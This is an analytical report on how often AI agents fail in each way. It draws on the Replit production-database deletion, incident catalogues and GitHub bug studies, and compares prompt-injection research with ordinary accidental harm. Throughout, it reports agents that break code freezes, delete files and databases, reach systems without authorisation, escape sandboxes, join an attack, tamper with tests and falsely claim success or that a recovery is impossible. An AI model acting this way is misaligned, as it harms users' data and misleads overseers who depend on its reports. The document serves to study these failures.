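# How often AI agents fail in each way, and whether safety research studies the failures that happen most

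## What counts as an agent failure, and what does it mean to rank one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Coding agents edit files, run tests and install software. Computer-use agents click and type in web pages and desktop applications. Millions of people use such programs, and since 2025 users have reported agents that deleted databases, overwrote source files and sent payments they should not have sent. Some of these failures began with an attacker, while others happened during ordinary work for the agent's user.

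Much research on agent safety concentrates on attackers, especially on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. Whether that emphasis fits the failures people suffer depends on how we rank failures, and the ranking depends on what we count as a failure.

### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that coding agents share. The user starts the agent in a project folder and states a task. The harness passes the model the task and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a shell command. The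 harness may ask the user to approve the call before running it. It then returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can include hundreds of these calls.

The harness runs local commands with the user's privileges. If the user's account can erase a home directory or reach a company's live database, so can the agent, unless something in between prevents it. The model also receives results only as text. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

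Harnesses restrict which folders the built-in tools can access, check shell commands against lists of allowed and forbidden patterns, and sometimes run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine. Approval prompts are the most visible barrier, but users often tire of them and approve everything, or turn them off in what programmers call "YOLO mode".

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and publishes software from plain-language requests. The fullest first-hand account is SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction many times, with eleven warnings in capital letters.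 During the freeze the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles from the production database, which the live application used. Lemkin had not realised that development work used the same database.

The agent's reason for running the commands is less certain. Lemkin questioned it afterwards and posted the replies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one reply in which the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", apparently after database queries came back empty. That explanation deserves little weight, because a model asked for its reasons produces a plausible answer, true or not, and this agent had already given several false answers.

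The agent made false statements both before and after it deleted the database, and some of the coverage conflated the two. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day and places the complaints about fake data, fake reports and untrue unit-test results before the deletion. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports Lemkin's charge that the agent fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion, but the order of the posts gives little support to that charge.

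Ignorance would explain the rollback error about as well as concealment would. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin considered both possibilities, and quotes his later view that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's statement.

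Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main facts on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the agent, working in development, had deleted production data, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." Masad promised a refund and a postmortem. He said Replit had begun to separate development from production databases automatically and would add a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. That same day, Lemkin posted that the agent had broken the freeze again, and SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce one. The database change went further than the planning mode because, according to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

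A company executive has confirmed the deletion, and most such reports lack that kind of confirmation. The evidence for the exact sequence of commands is still Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

### Failure mode, cause and harm

An incident in which an AI agent deletes a company's database has a failure mode, a cause and a harm. A failure mode is a recurring way in which an agent goes wrong, in this case acting on the wrong database. The cause is whatever made that happen, and the harm is what somebody lost as a result.

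Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Replit case under controlled conditions. Their paper, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, divides every report into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. In Lemkin's account, the task was to build an application, and the environment was a project under a code freeze. The hazard was a database that development shared with the live site. The action was a set of destructive commands, and the harm was the loss of live records. The division is useful because the parts can vary independently. If the databases had been separate, the same commands would have destroyed some test data, and nobody would have written about it. Without a working rollback, SaaStr would have lost its records permanently, which nearly happened because Lemkin believed the agent.

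Causes are harder to pin down than harms, since one event usually has several. Zhong and colleagues sort causes by whether they lie with the model, the harness or the user, and allow a report to count under more than one heading. The Replit deletion could go under all three because the model broke an instruction, the platform gave it write access to live data and had no means of enforcing a freeze, and the user did not know that the databases were the same. Wang and colleagues instead choose the single cause closest to the agent's decision. Their labels include "wrong target", which covers deleting the wrong database, and "instruction disregard", which covers breaking an explicit rule such as a code freeze. The Replit deletion fits both labels but can be given only one. Any table of the most common causes therefore depends partly on the labelling rule.

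Some reported events don't count as agent failures. Zhong and colleagues leave out reports in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Wang and colleagues found a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Harm that happened and harm that could happen

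A month before the Replit deletion, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, classifies the two events differently. The Replit case is realised harm, a consequence that a real person or organisation suffered. The Copilot case is a demonstrated attack, because researchers proved that it worked on a shipped product but no source documents a customer who lost anything. Even a proof of concept on a live system stays "demonstrated" unless it affected a real party.

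A third group consists of flaws with no shown impact. For example, a harness might block the usual delete command but let the agent delete the same file through a line of Python. That flaw is worth fixing even if nobody has lost a file to it. Zhong and colleagues found all three groups among 290 public reports of agents misusing files: 158 with confirmed harm, 49 with a demonstrated attack path and 83 with a flaw alone. Close to half of the reports therefore involved no confirmed harm.

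The word "incident" obscures this difference because researchers define it differently. Zhong and colleagues use it only for confirmed harm. Wang and colleagues also include demonstrations on shipped products, threat reports, and tests that AI companies ran on their own models. In this report, an incident is a reported event in which an agent's action caused harm, and numbers from a study with a broader definition should appear with that definition.

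### Attackers, accidents and the cases between

An adversarial failure is one that someone caused on purpose, for example through planted instructions or a malicious software package. A non-adversarial failure happens during ordinary use, with no attacker. Kumar and colleagues call this a "safety failure" and test for it by asking whether an adversary supplied the trigger. The Replit case is a safety failure by this test because no adversary was involved.

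Other events are harder to classify. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, a list from a long-running public archive of AI failures, includes an OpenAI agent that reportedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task. The agent overstepped its task, but nobody had attacked it or, as far as the entry shows, asked it to break in. The event looks like an intrusion to the portal's operators, but the failure is non-adversarial because no person set out to cause it.

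The same holds on a larger scale for an event in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. According to Wang and colleagues, some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and found one another on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them. A classification based on whether an attack took place would count this as adversarial, but one based on whether a person intended it would not. The definition used here is based on the person's intent, so it puts the Hugging Face attack in the same broad class as a deleted test folder. That grouping is uncomfortable, which is a good reason to report agents that overstep their task separately from plain accidents.

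Misuse is hard to classify for a different reason. The AI Incident Database also lists a state-linked group that reportedly tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into automating most of an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets. That failure is adversarial because someone caused it on purpose, but the attacker was the agent's own user and the victims were outsiders. In another entry, an agent named MJ Rathbun published an accusatory blog post about a volunteer software maintainer who had turned down its code. The database lists the agent's deployer as unknown, and without that person's instructions we can only guess whether the failure was adversarial. It can even be unclear whether the AI system was the one that acted. Kumar and colleagues flag that judgement as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

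### Three ways to rank failures

Once events have labels, the simplest way to rank failure modes is by the number of reports that describe each one. A ranking by rate divides that count by the number of agent runs or actions in which the failure could have occurred. A ranking by expected loss multiplies the rate by severity, the average loss from one failure.

These can disagree completely. The figures below are invented.

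| Failure mode | Failures | Runs exposed to it | Failures per 10,000 exposed runs | Average cost of one failure | Expected loss per exposed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting unsaved work | 500 | 1,000,000 | 5 | $100 | $0.05 |
| Changing the wrong database | 40 | 20,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $2.00 |
| Leaking a password after prompt injection | 10 | 100,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $5.00 |

Overwriting work ranks first by count, followed by using the wrong database and then leaking a password. Using the wrong database ranks first by rate, because few runs touch a live database and those runs go wrong more often. Ranking by expected loss reverses the order by count, putting leaking a password first and overwriting work last.

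This can happen only if the denominators differ, because dividing all three counts by the same total number of runs would reproduce the order by count. The result also depends on the cost column, where real figures are scarcest. Leaked passwords have the highest expected loss only if a leak costs more than $20,000 on average; at $5,000, they fall below the wrong database. Someone who cares about total damage, rather than the risk in a single run, would multiply failures by cost and get another order, with leaked passwords at $500,000, overwritten work at $50,000 and the wrong database at $40,000.

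Public sources can fill in only the first column. Kumar and colleagues state that their catalogue samples public disclosures and has no denominators, so rates can't be calculated from its counts. The counts also suffer from reporting bias, because some kinds of failure are more likely than others to become public. Severity varies even within one failure mode, as the Replit rollback showed.

Researchers choose which failures to study by starting from a threat model, a statement of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it and what would be harmed. Their choices might be based on failure counts, on informal estimates of rates or expected losses, or on salience, meaning how readily a failure comes to mind, whatever its frequency. A clever attack on a famous product is easier to remember and to publish than a test suite that wipes a database table. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks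 built from attacks measure the risk that researchers demonstrate, while most of the harm they found in practice involved no attacker. That mismatch alone does not show poor judgement, since a rare failure can rank first on expected loss. But defending the choice on those grounds requires an estimate of the loss, to show that it is large enough to make up for the low count.

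## Which failures lead in the public incident catalogues?

Prompt injection is the most frequent failure in the public record of AI agents if researchers' demonstrations are counted. Among incidents that harmed someone, it is almost absent, and ordinary mistakes such as deleting the wrong database are the most common. The best evidence for both findings is the catalogue that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026 as part of ROGUE-AI, their project to recreate reported incidents under controlled conditions. Harmful attacks make up a much larger share of the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released two months earlier. Differences in what each team included could explain most of that gap, but probably not all of it.

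### How 253 reports became 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web in six rounds, which produced 253 distinct incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. It confirmed 168 records unchanged and 76 more after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two records contradicted their sources and seven stayed unconfirmed, which left 244 confirmed incidents. Since 30% of the records needed correcting, counts taken straight from headlines are unreliable. A record could also pass this check if its source was wrong, as a victim's own post might be.

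Wang and colleagues further cut the 244 to 199. They kept an event only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the event could be reproduced without training a model. They also left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and every case of what they call malicious operation, in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. An attack on a company by a ransomware gang running its own coding agent would therefore be excluded.

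Two language models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read a summary of each incident and labelled its setting, root cause, adversary and harm, among other things. Wang and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.65 for whether the agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 for the adversary. A third model settled the 134 incidents on which the two differed. One of the human authors then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root cause labels in all of them. This is reassuring, but an error rate of nearly 10% could still produce 30 agreements out of 30.

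### One pool, two rankings

Researchers' demonstrations on shipped products make up 89 of the 199 incidents. Another 72 are cases of harm in the wild, 28 are failures that AI companies found in their own evaluations, and 10 come from threat reports about attack campaigns against agents. The ranking of root causes in the 72 cases of harm in the wild is almost completely different from the ranking across all 199 incidents.

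| Root cause | What it covers | All incidents (199) | Harm in the wild (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Obeying planted text, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Taking a high-impact step that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Leaving the task's scope, tampering with tests or escaping a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
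| Wrong target | Acting on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Breaking an explicit rule from the user | 8 | 7 |
| All other causes | Malicious components, false statements that someone relied on, botched recoveries from errors, and manipulation in conversation | 30 | 9 |

Prompt injection accounts for 82 incidents, or 41% of the pool, and 76 of them are demonstrations. Most of these demonstrations disclosed data (44) or made unauthorised changes to systems (27). An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrated attacks, but in only 10 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Wrong-target failures, by contrast with prompt injection, had a real victim in 23 of 25 cases.

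Data loss was the most common harm in real-world use, with 32 of the 72 incidents, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches with 10 each. In a typical wrong-target case, Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs an online course platform. Wang and colleagues' category of unchecked authority includes coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories through employees' accounts. In another incident, an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open agent program, condensed its conversation history and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

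The finding that most incidents involved no attacker is more reliable than the ranking of causes. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 incidents without access to the earlier labels, and the two sets of labels matched on whether an attacker was present in 66 incidents. Even if the other six were all reclassified from accidents to attacks, 56 of the 72 would still have no attacker. The root-cause labels matched in only 55 incidents, so the two-incident lead of wrong target over unchecked authority means very little.

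The labelling guide also affects the ranking. Labellers could choose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. They had to file the deletion of a wrong database under "wrong target", even if the user's task had been unclear. A guide that gave more weight to unclear tasks or excessive permissions could produce a different ranking from the same events.

Adversarial incidents increased from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while non-adversarial incidents increased from 13 to 77. Part of the second increase comes from AI companies publishing what went wrong in their own tests. Of the 90 non-adversarial incidents, 62 involve harm in the wild and one is a demonstration, so the other 27 must come almost entirely from evaluations. Harm in the wild also increased, since only 13 non-adversarial incidents of any kind date from 2025 and at least 49 of the 62 must therefore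 date from 2026. That increase could come from more users, or users more willing to complain, without any agent becoming less reliable.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues relied on human curators to build the Registry. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, threat intelligence, press coverage and court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records, with disclosures dating from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Each record includes a verbatim quotation from a source the team retrieved. The counts exclude another 52 leads that lacked a usable source. One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking all 487 records, so the Registry has no independent measure of agreement between the two.

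Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in both collecting and coding the incidents, because their employer sells agent-security products. It is hard to guess which way this might bias the results, since a security vendor benefits from a record full of attacks but can also sell protection against accidents.

The Registry sorts events by how they became public. The two right-hand columns below cover only generative systems in which the agent acted, so they are the fairer comparison with Wang and colleagues. The figures in those columns are sums of the rows that Kumar and colleagues break down by the agent's level of autonomy.

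| Disclosure class | All records | Realised harm | Generative agent acted | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (attack, misuse or campaign) | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure (no adversary supplied the trigger) | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

The last two classes account for 285 of the 487 records but only five cases of realised harm. In one of the five, a research demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. So both catalogues contain many demonstrated attacks that had no victim.

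That contrast comes partly from how the records are coded. When a researcher reports a flaw before anyone exploits it, the record has no victim. If criminals exploit the same flaw later, Kumar and colleagues open a new record, provided the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of harm. We therefore can't conclude from "2 of 199" that the other 197 vulnerabilities never hurt anyone.

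About half of the 87 harmful safety failures involve physical machines that steer themselves without a generative model, so the figure does not describe coding agents alone. The full catalogue has 44 records on these machines, 43 of which involve realised harm, and simple arithmetic implies that essentially all of them are counted among the safety failures.

### Why the two catalogues disagree about attackers

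Among generative agents that acted, the Registry lists 44 harmful attacks and 34 harmful safety failures, so attacks are 56% of the combined total. Wang and colleagues find an attacker in only 10 of 72 harmful incidents, or 14%. This gap needs explaining because both teams used much the same public record.

Some of the confusion comes from two definitions of "in the wild". Wang and colleagues use it for real harm, with or without an attacker. The catalogue's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, defines it as "observed attack, misuse, or campaign", which excludes accidents, however much damage they do.

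The most likely cause of the gap is a difference in how misuse is counted. When a criminal runs an agent against someone else, the Registry can record an attack in the wild, but Wang and colleagues exclude the event as malicious operation. Such cases are not rare. Besides the Claude Code espionage campaign, the AI Incident Database lists an intruder who reportedly left an agent called Hermes working unattended in the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance, and a ransomware operator, JADEPUFFER, that reportedly used a language model to attack a production database.

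The published totals allow a rough test of whether this exclusion could explain the gap between 14% and 56%. Wang and colleagues dropped 45 verified incidents for all reasons combined, and the Registry has 34 more harmful attacks than they do, so malicious owners could in principle account for all 34. If all 45 dropped incidents were harmful attacks, which is surely too generous, attackers would be behind 55 of 117 harmful incidents, or 47%. That would explain most of the gap but not all of it.

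How campaigns are counted makes less difference. Wang and colleagues count their 10 campaigns separately from harm in the wild. Including all 10 would give 20 attacks in 82 incidents, or 24%, and adding the 45 excluded incidents as well would raise the share to 51%. Repeated counting does not inflate the Registry's figure, because Kumar and colleagues record each campaign once, however many packages or victims it involved.

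Wang and colleagues also require that the agent's own choice caused the harm. The comparison accounts for much of this difference by leaving out Registry records in which the AI was only a target or a person acted on its output. Kumar and colleagues' criterion is still somewhat looser, because they count an agent as having acted if it automatically fetches a planted link. Removing the cases they flag as doubtful reduces the harmful records in which any agent acted from 124 to 100. If all 24 removed records were attacks involving generative agents, the Registry would be left with 20 attacks and 34 safety failures. Safety failures would then outnumber attacks, but attacks would still make up 37%, well above 14%.

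None of these exclusions explains why the Registry lists only 34 harms by generative agents with no attacker involved, when Wang and colleagues list 62. The Registry covers more years, but it stops in early September 2026, and reports of accidents were multiplying that year. Its search also drew heavily on vulnerability advisories, threat intelligence and researchers' disclosures, which exist to report security problems. Wang and colleagues organised their first round of searches by area of agent use, and their sources include a post on X about lost family photos and an issue on Claude Code's bug tracker. People who lose files by accident are more likely to report it in those places than to write a security advisory.

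The exclusion of malicious owners is therefore big enough to be the main cause of the difference in attacks, and differences in searching and dates probably explain much of the rest. The totals alone can't confirm this, but both teams make their records available, so matching them record by record could. Wang and colleagues' figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how its own agent will go wrong, because a criminal's agent obeying the criminal is a different problem. The Registry is the better guide to how often agents take part in deliberate harm, but its 44 harmful attacks don't measure prompt injection, because they also include misuse and attacks by other routes.

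### What the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor add

The AI Incident Database is most useful for the details of single events. Its entries identify who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed, which makes it easier to tell a hijacked agent from one that a criminal operated. The database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* features the Replit case and two deletions from July 2026. In one, a helper agent in OpenAI's Codex reportedly misread the variable that holds the home directory's path and erased most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory. In the other, the engineer Bruno Lemos asked an agent for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests, and their clean-up step emptied a table in the live database because the test database's address pointed there. The fourth featured entry describes a ransomware operator who used the coding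 agent Cursor.

Many entries on the database's broader page about agents concern tests whose effects spread beyond the test environment. During one Anthropic evaluation, for example, a Claude model reportedly published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Press coverage of the entries is uneven. The database links 34 reports to the Claude Code espionage campaign, five to the Replit deletion and two to the loss of DataTalks.Club's systems.

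The AI Incident Database is a poor source for ranking failures by frequency because it groups a new case as a "variant" of a known incident if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This sensibly avoids hundreds of near-identical pages, but the more often one product repeats a mistake, the more cases can be grouped under a single entry. Ordinary deletions by AI agents are the most likely to be undercounted this way.

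The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that clusters news articles into incidents and hazards. Software writes the summaries and the explanations for each label, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. The monitor includes accidents. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how a Cursor agent deleted the data of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database also has an entry for PocketOS, so adding the two sources together would count the incident twice.

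The OECD monitor's labels are too loose to use for counting. In July 2025 a hacker inserted instructions to wipe users' files into an official update of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* reports that safeguards prevented any actual damage, but its generated explanation classifies the event as an incident because of the risk. Kumar and colleagues would not count the event as realised harm.

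Clustering causes other errors. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) justifies its label with deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud service and a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, none of which concerns ROME. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) treats a general trend as a single incident. The monitor is useful for finding events, but each one needs checking at its source before it is counted.

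### Lists with a narrower purpose

Some related collections select their cases in ways that rule out a ranking of failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It finds both overreach and deception in 25 of them. The list excludes honest mistakes, such as mistaking a live database for a test copy, so it cannot show how common deliberate overreach is compared with plain error.

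The security company Cyera has published a much larger list, with a finding similar to that of Wang and colleagues. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 344 verified cases from an initial 7,246 public records. In 188 of those cases, there was no external attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject, and another of its publications, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), belongs to a series that promotes the launch of its Agent Guardian product.

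The list also has problems unrelated to who published it. Halamish and Tokarev describe the same 188 cases in one place as harm without an attacker and in another as cases that touched production environments, which is a different criterion. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude and reviewed the results by hand, but they give no measure of agreement. The list is also not independent confirmation of the other catalogues, because its sources include the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor.

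It is still useful as a source of leads. Deletion and destruction of code is the largest group in its breakdown of real-world damage, at 65 of 137 incidents, which fits the prominence of data loss in ROGUE-AI. It also covers agents that run up bills, a harm that is easy to overlook beside a deleted database. Halamish and Tokarev mention three separate cases of agents caught in loops, each costing $47,000. Several of their other examples come from Claude Code's public issue tracker, including a user's report that the agent had deleted much of a Windows drive after about 40 minutes unattended.

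## Which failures lead in bug trackers and users' own reports?

Most of the bugs that users report in coding agents are mundane, such as failed server requests, broken terminal displays and hanging commands. When researchers search the same kinds of reports for harm, they most often find agents disobeying instructions and destroying files. Prompt injection ranks low in both studies that counted it.

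Bug trackers and forums also record small losses, such as a day of unsaved work. These reports usually come from the person who suffered the loss, and researchers can rarely check them against a second source.

### Most bugs in coding agents are not safety failures

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined bugs reported in the public GitHub issue trackers of three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The trackers held 26,675 issues, of which 6,051 were closed bug reports. The researchers removed duplicates, obsolete reports, tests and users' own mistakes, which left 3,864 bugs closed by 12 December 2025. They gave each bug one type, one root cause and one symptom.

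Functional bugs, in which a core feature did not work, make up 67.0% of the total. Usability and display problems account for 17.9%, incompatibility with the user's system 7.6%, poor performance 5.9% and security bugs 1.7%. The most common root causes are errors in connecting to other software (21.4%) and in configuration (15.9%). The model's behaviour accounts for 10.0%, including 145 bugs in which it did not follow explicit instructions.

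Failures like those in the incident catalogues are far down the list of symptoms. Zhang and colleagues found 38 bugs in which the agent made changes beyond the user's request, 41 in which it acted without authorisation and 45 in which it reported an action it had not carried out. Together these are 3.2% of the total. The share rises to 4.3% with the 33 bugs that let the agent into restricted files and the eight that leaked credentials.

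The true share of safety failures is probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues generally counted a model error as a bug only if the agent went wrong consistently on similar requests. A single misread instruction that made someone lose a project might not qualify. Their sample also omits every issue that was still open. They add that issue trackers have several biases, one of which is that developers tend to report failures that block their work and put up with poor output they can correct.

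This ranking can help an engineer decide which component to fix first. Anyone studying harm has to discard more than 90% of these bugs, and which failure ranks first among the rest depends largely on the rule used to discard them.

### Broken instructions and destructive commands

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, filtered GitHub issues for harm. They started with 16,586 issues from 13 repositories, including those of Claude Code and Code Llama, an open model for writing code. A vote among three language models cut these to 789 candidates. Human readers then rejected setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and functional bugs with no operational impact, leaving 547 confirmed safety failures, or 3.3% of the original issues. The filter therefore removed most of the kinds of bug that lead Zhang and colleagues' ranking.

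Al Hasan and Biswas define safety as the absence of unintended harm during benign use. They conclude that the most consequential failures arise in ordinary tasks rather than from adversarial misuse, but the issues they studied can't support that comparison because their definition excludes attacks.

An issue could receive several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Failure | What it covers | Issues | Share of 547 |
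|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | Breaking an explicit rule or disregarding a direct request | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Getting around an access control, a list of forbidden actions or a sandbox | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the project's state or of rules set earlier | 89 | 16.3% |
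| Deception | Claiming to have done or investigated something without evidence of it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Producing false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposing passwords, keys or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |

Al Hasan and Biswas use one report as an example of both constraint violation and deception. A developer told Claude Code to add new code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then said it had undone the change when it had not. It also added a software library that did not work on that platform, and the live service crashed.

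This method raises the count for constraint violation more than for the other labels. An agent can break a rule by deleting a file, reading a password or editing the wrong folder, so the label can accompany almost any other failure. The 40.4% figure is the share of reports in which an agent broke a rule at some point, not the share in which rule-breaking was the main problem.

The annotators applied the labels consistently. After training together on 100 issues, two of them labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues, and their agreement with the first author (Cohen's kappa) was 0.93 and 1.00. This agreement doesn't show that the reports themselves are accurate, and they may omit the prompt that led to the failure.

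The ranking also changed over time. Contextual forgetting peaked at 22 labels in September 2025, then fell every month to five in January 2026, although the total number of labels in December was close to its August high. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to handle longer conversations may explain the fall, but they could not test this because many reports do not identify the model version.

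### What "deception" means in these counts

Al Hasan and Biswas use the label "deception" for a pattern in the agent's output, regardless of motive. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running any tests gets the label whether the cause was a lost error message, a guess or something closer to concealment. Fabrication also requires false supporting evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas combine deception, fabrication and false assurance into a group of 189 incidents. If that total is a simple sum, it counts an issue with two of these labels twice.

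Zhong and colleagues studied how agents reacted after misusing files. In 68% of the reports that describe a reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11% it made false statements about what had happened, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a public report rarely contains enough evidence to show that the agent meant to mislead.

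The 68% matters more to anyone who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes. In most of these cases the agent gave no warning, so the user had to notice the damage. Where the reports cover this, 83% of users noticed at once and 10% noticed later. The other 8% never found out, mostly in cases reported by security researchers, where an agent silently sent credentials to someone else.

### How severe the failures were

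Al Hasan and Biswas graded severity from one to five and put 326 of the 547 failures in the top two grades. They rated 176 as high, meaning severe but recoverable with extensive manual work, and 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible. System degradation was the most common consequence, with 411 issues, followed by data loss with 170, security breaches with 101 and financial loss with 48. Some issues fall into more than one of these categories.

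The critical grade covers very different losses. It includes an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, and a $2,400 cloud bill that built up over six months after Claude Code chose an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes of data. The bill is a real loss, but not an immediate one. The grades also depend on descriptions by users who had just had a bad experience. Users are probably more likely to report severe failures, so the share among all agent failures could be much lower than 60%.

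Zhong and colleagues measured recovery more directly. Of the losses with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total and 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse, for example with Git, a program that stores earlier versions of code. These percentages cover only confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, because a flaw with no demonstrated impact leaves nothing to recover.

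Of the file operations that caused or could have caused harm, 44% were writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. When writing, agents replaced source files with placeholders, replaced real data with generated data or cut files to zero length. In 42% of cases the harm extended beyond the project folder, to system files, personal documents or stored credentials. Git offers little help there, because it normally tracks only selected files inside a project.

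### Which tasks the agents were doing

More than 65% of the 547 failures Al Hasan and Biswas studied happened during bug fixing or software setup and configuration. Bug fixing led to 125 constraint violations and 77 destructive operations, while setup and configuration led to 90 constraint violations and 65 destructive operations. The destructive operations add up to 142, but only 134 issues have that label, so some issues presumably count under both tasks. Documentation appears in 46 failures and optimisation in 18.

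Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this pattern to write access, since an agent that repairs or configures software has to change things. The explanation is plausible, but failure counts can't establish it without the number of tasks of each kind, because developers may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge in their limitations section that the figures are not comparative risks, but they write in their results section that the freedom to alter code significantly increases the likelihood of a failure.

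Severity within each task is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how often people assign that task. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half of those in documentation and optimisation. The comparison could still mislead if people report minor problems more readily for some tasks than for others. The optimisation group is also very small.

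### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Harness failures contribute to more of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports than model failures do. Some reports are counted more than once, both across and within the three rows.

| Where the cause lies | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), rigid access policies (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), unfollowed instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
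| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval prompts that did not show what a command would do (31) |

In 76 of the wrong-action reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50 reports the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. In one of those 27, the agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is the shell's shorthand for that directory.

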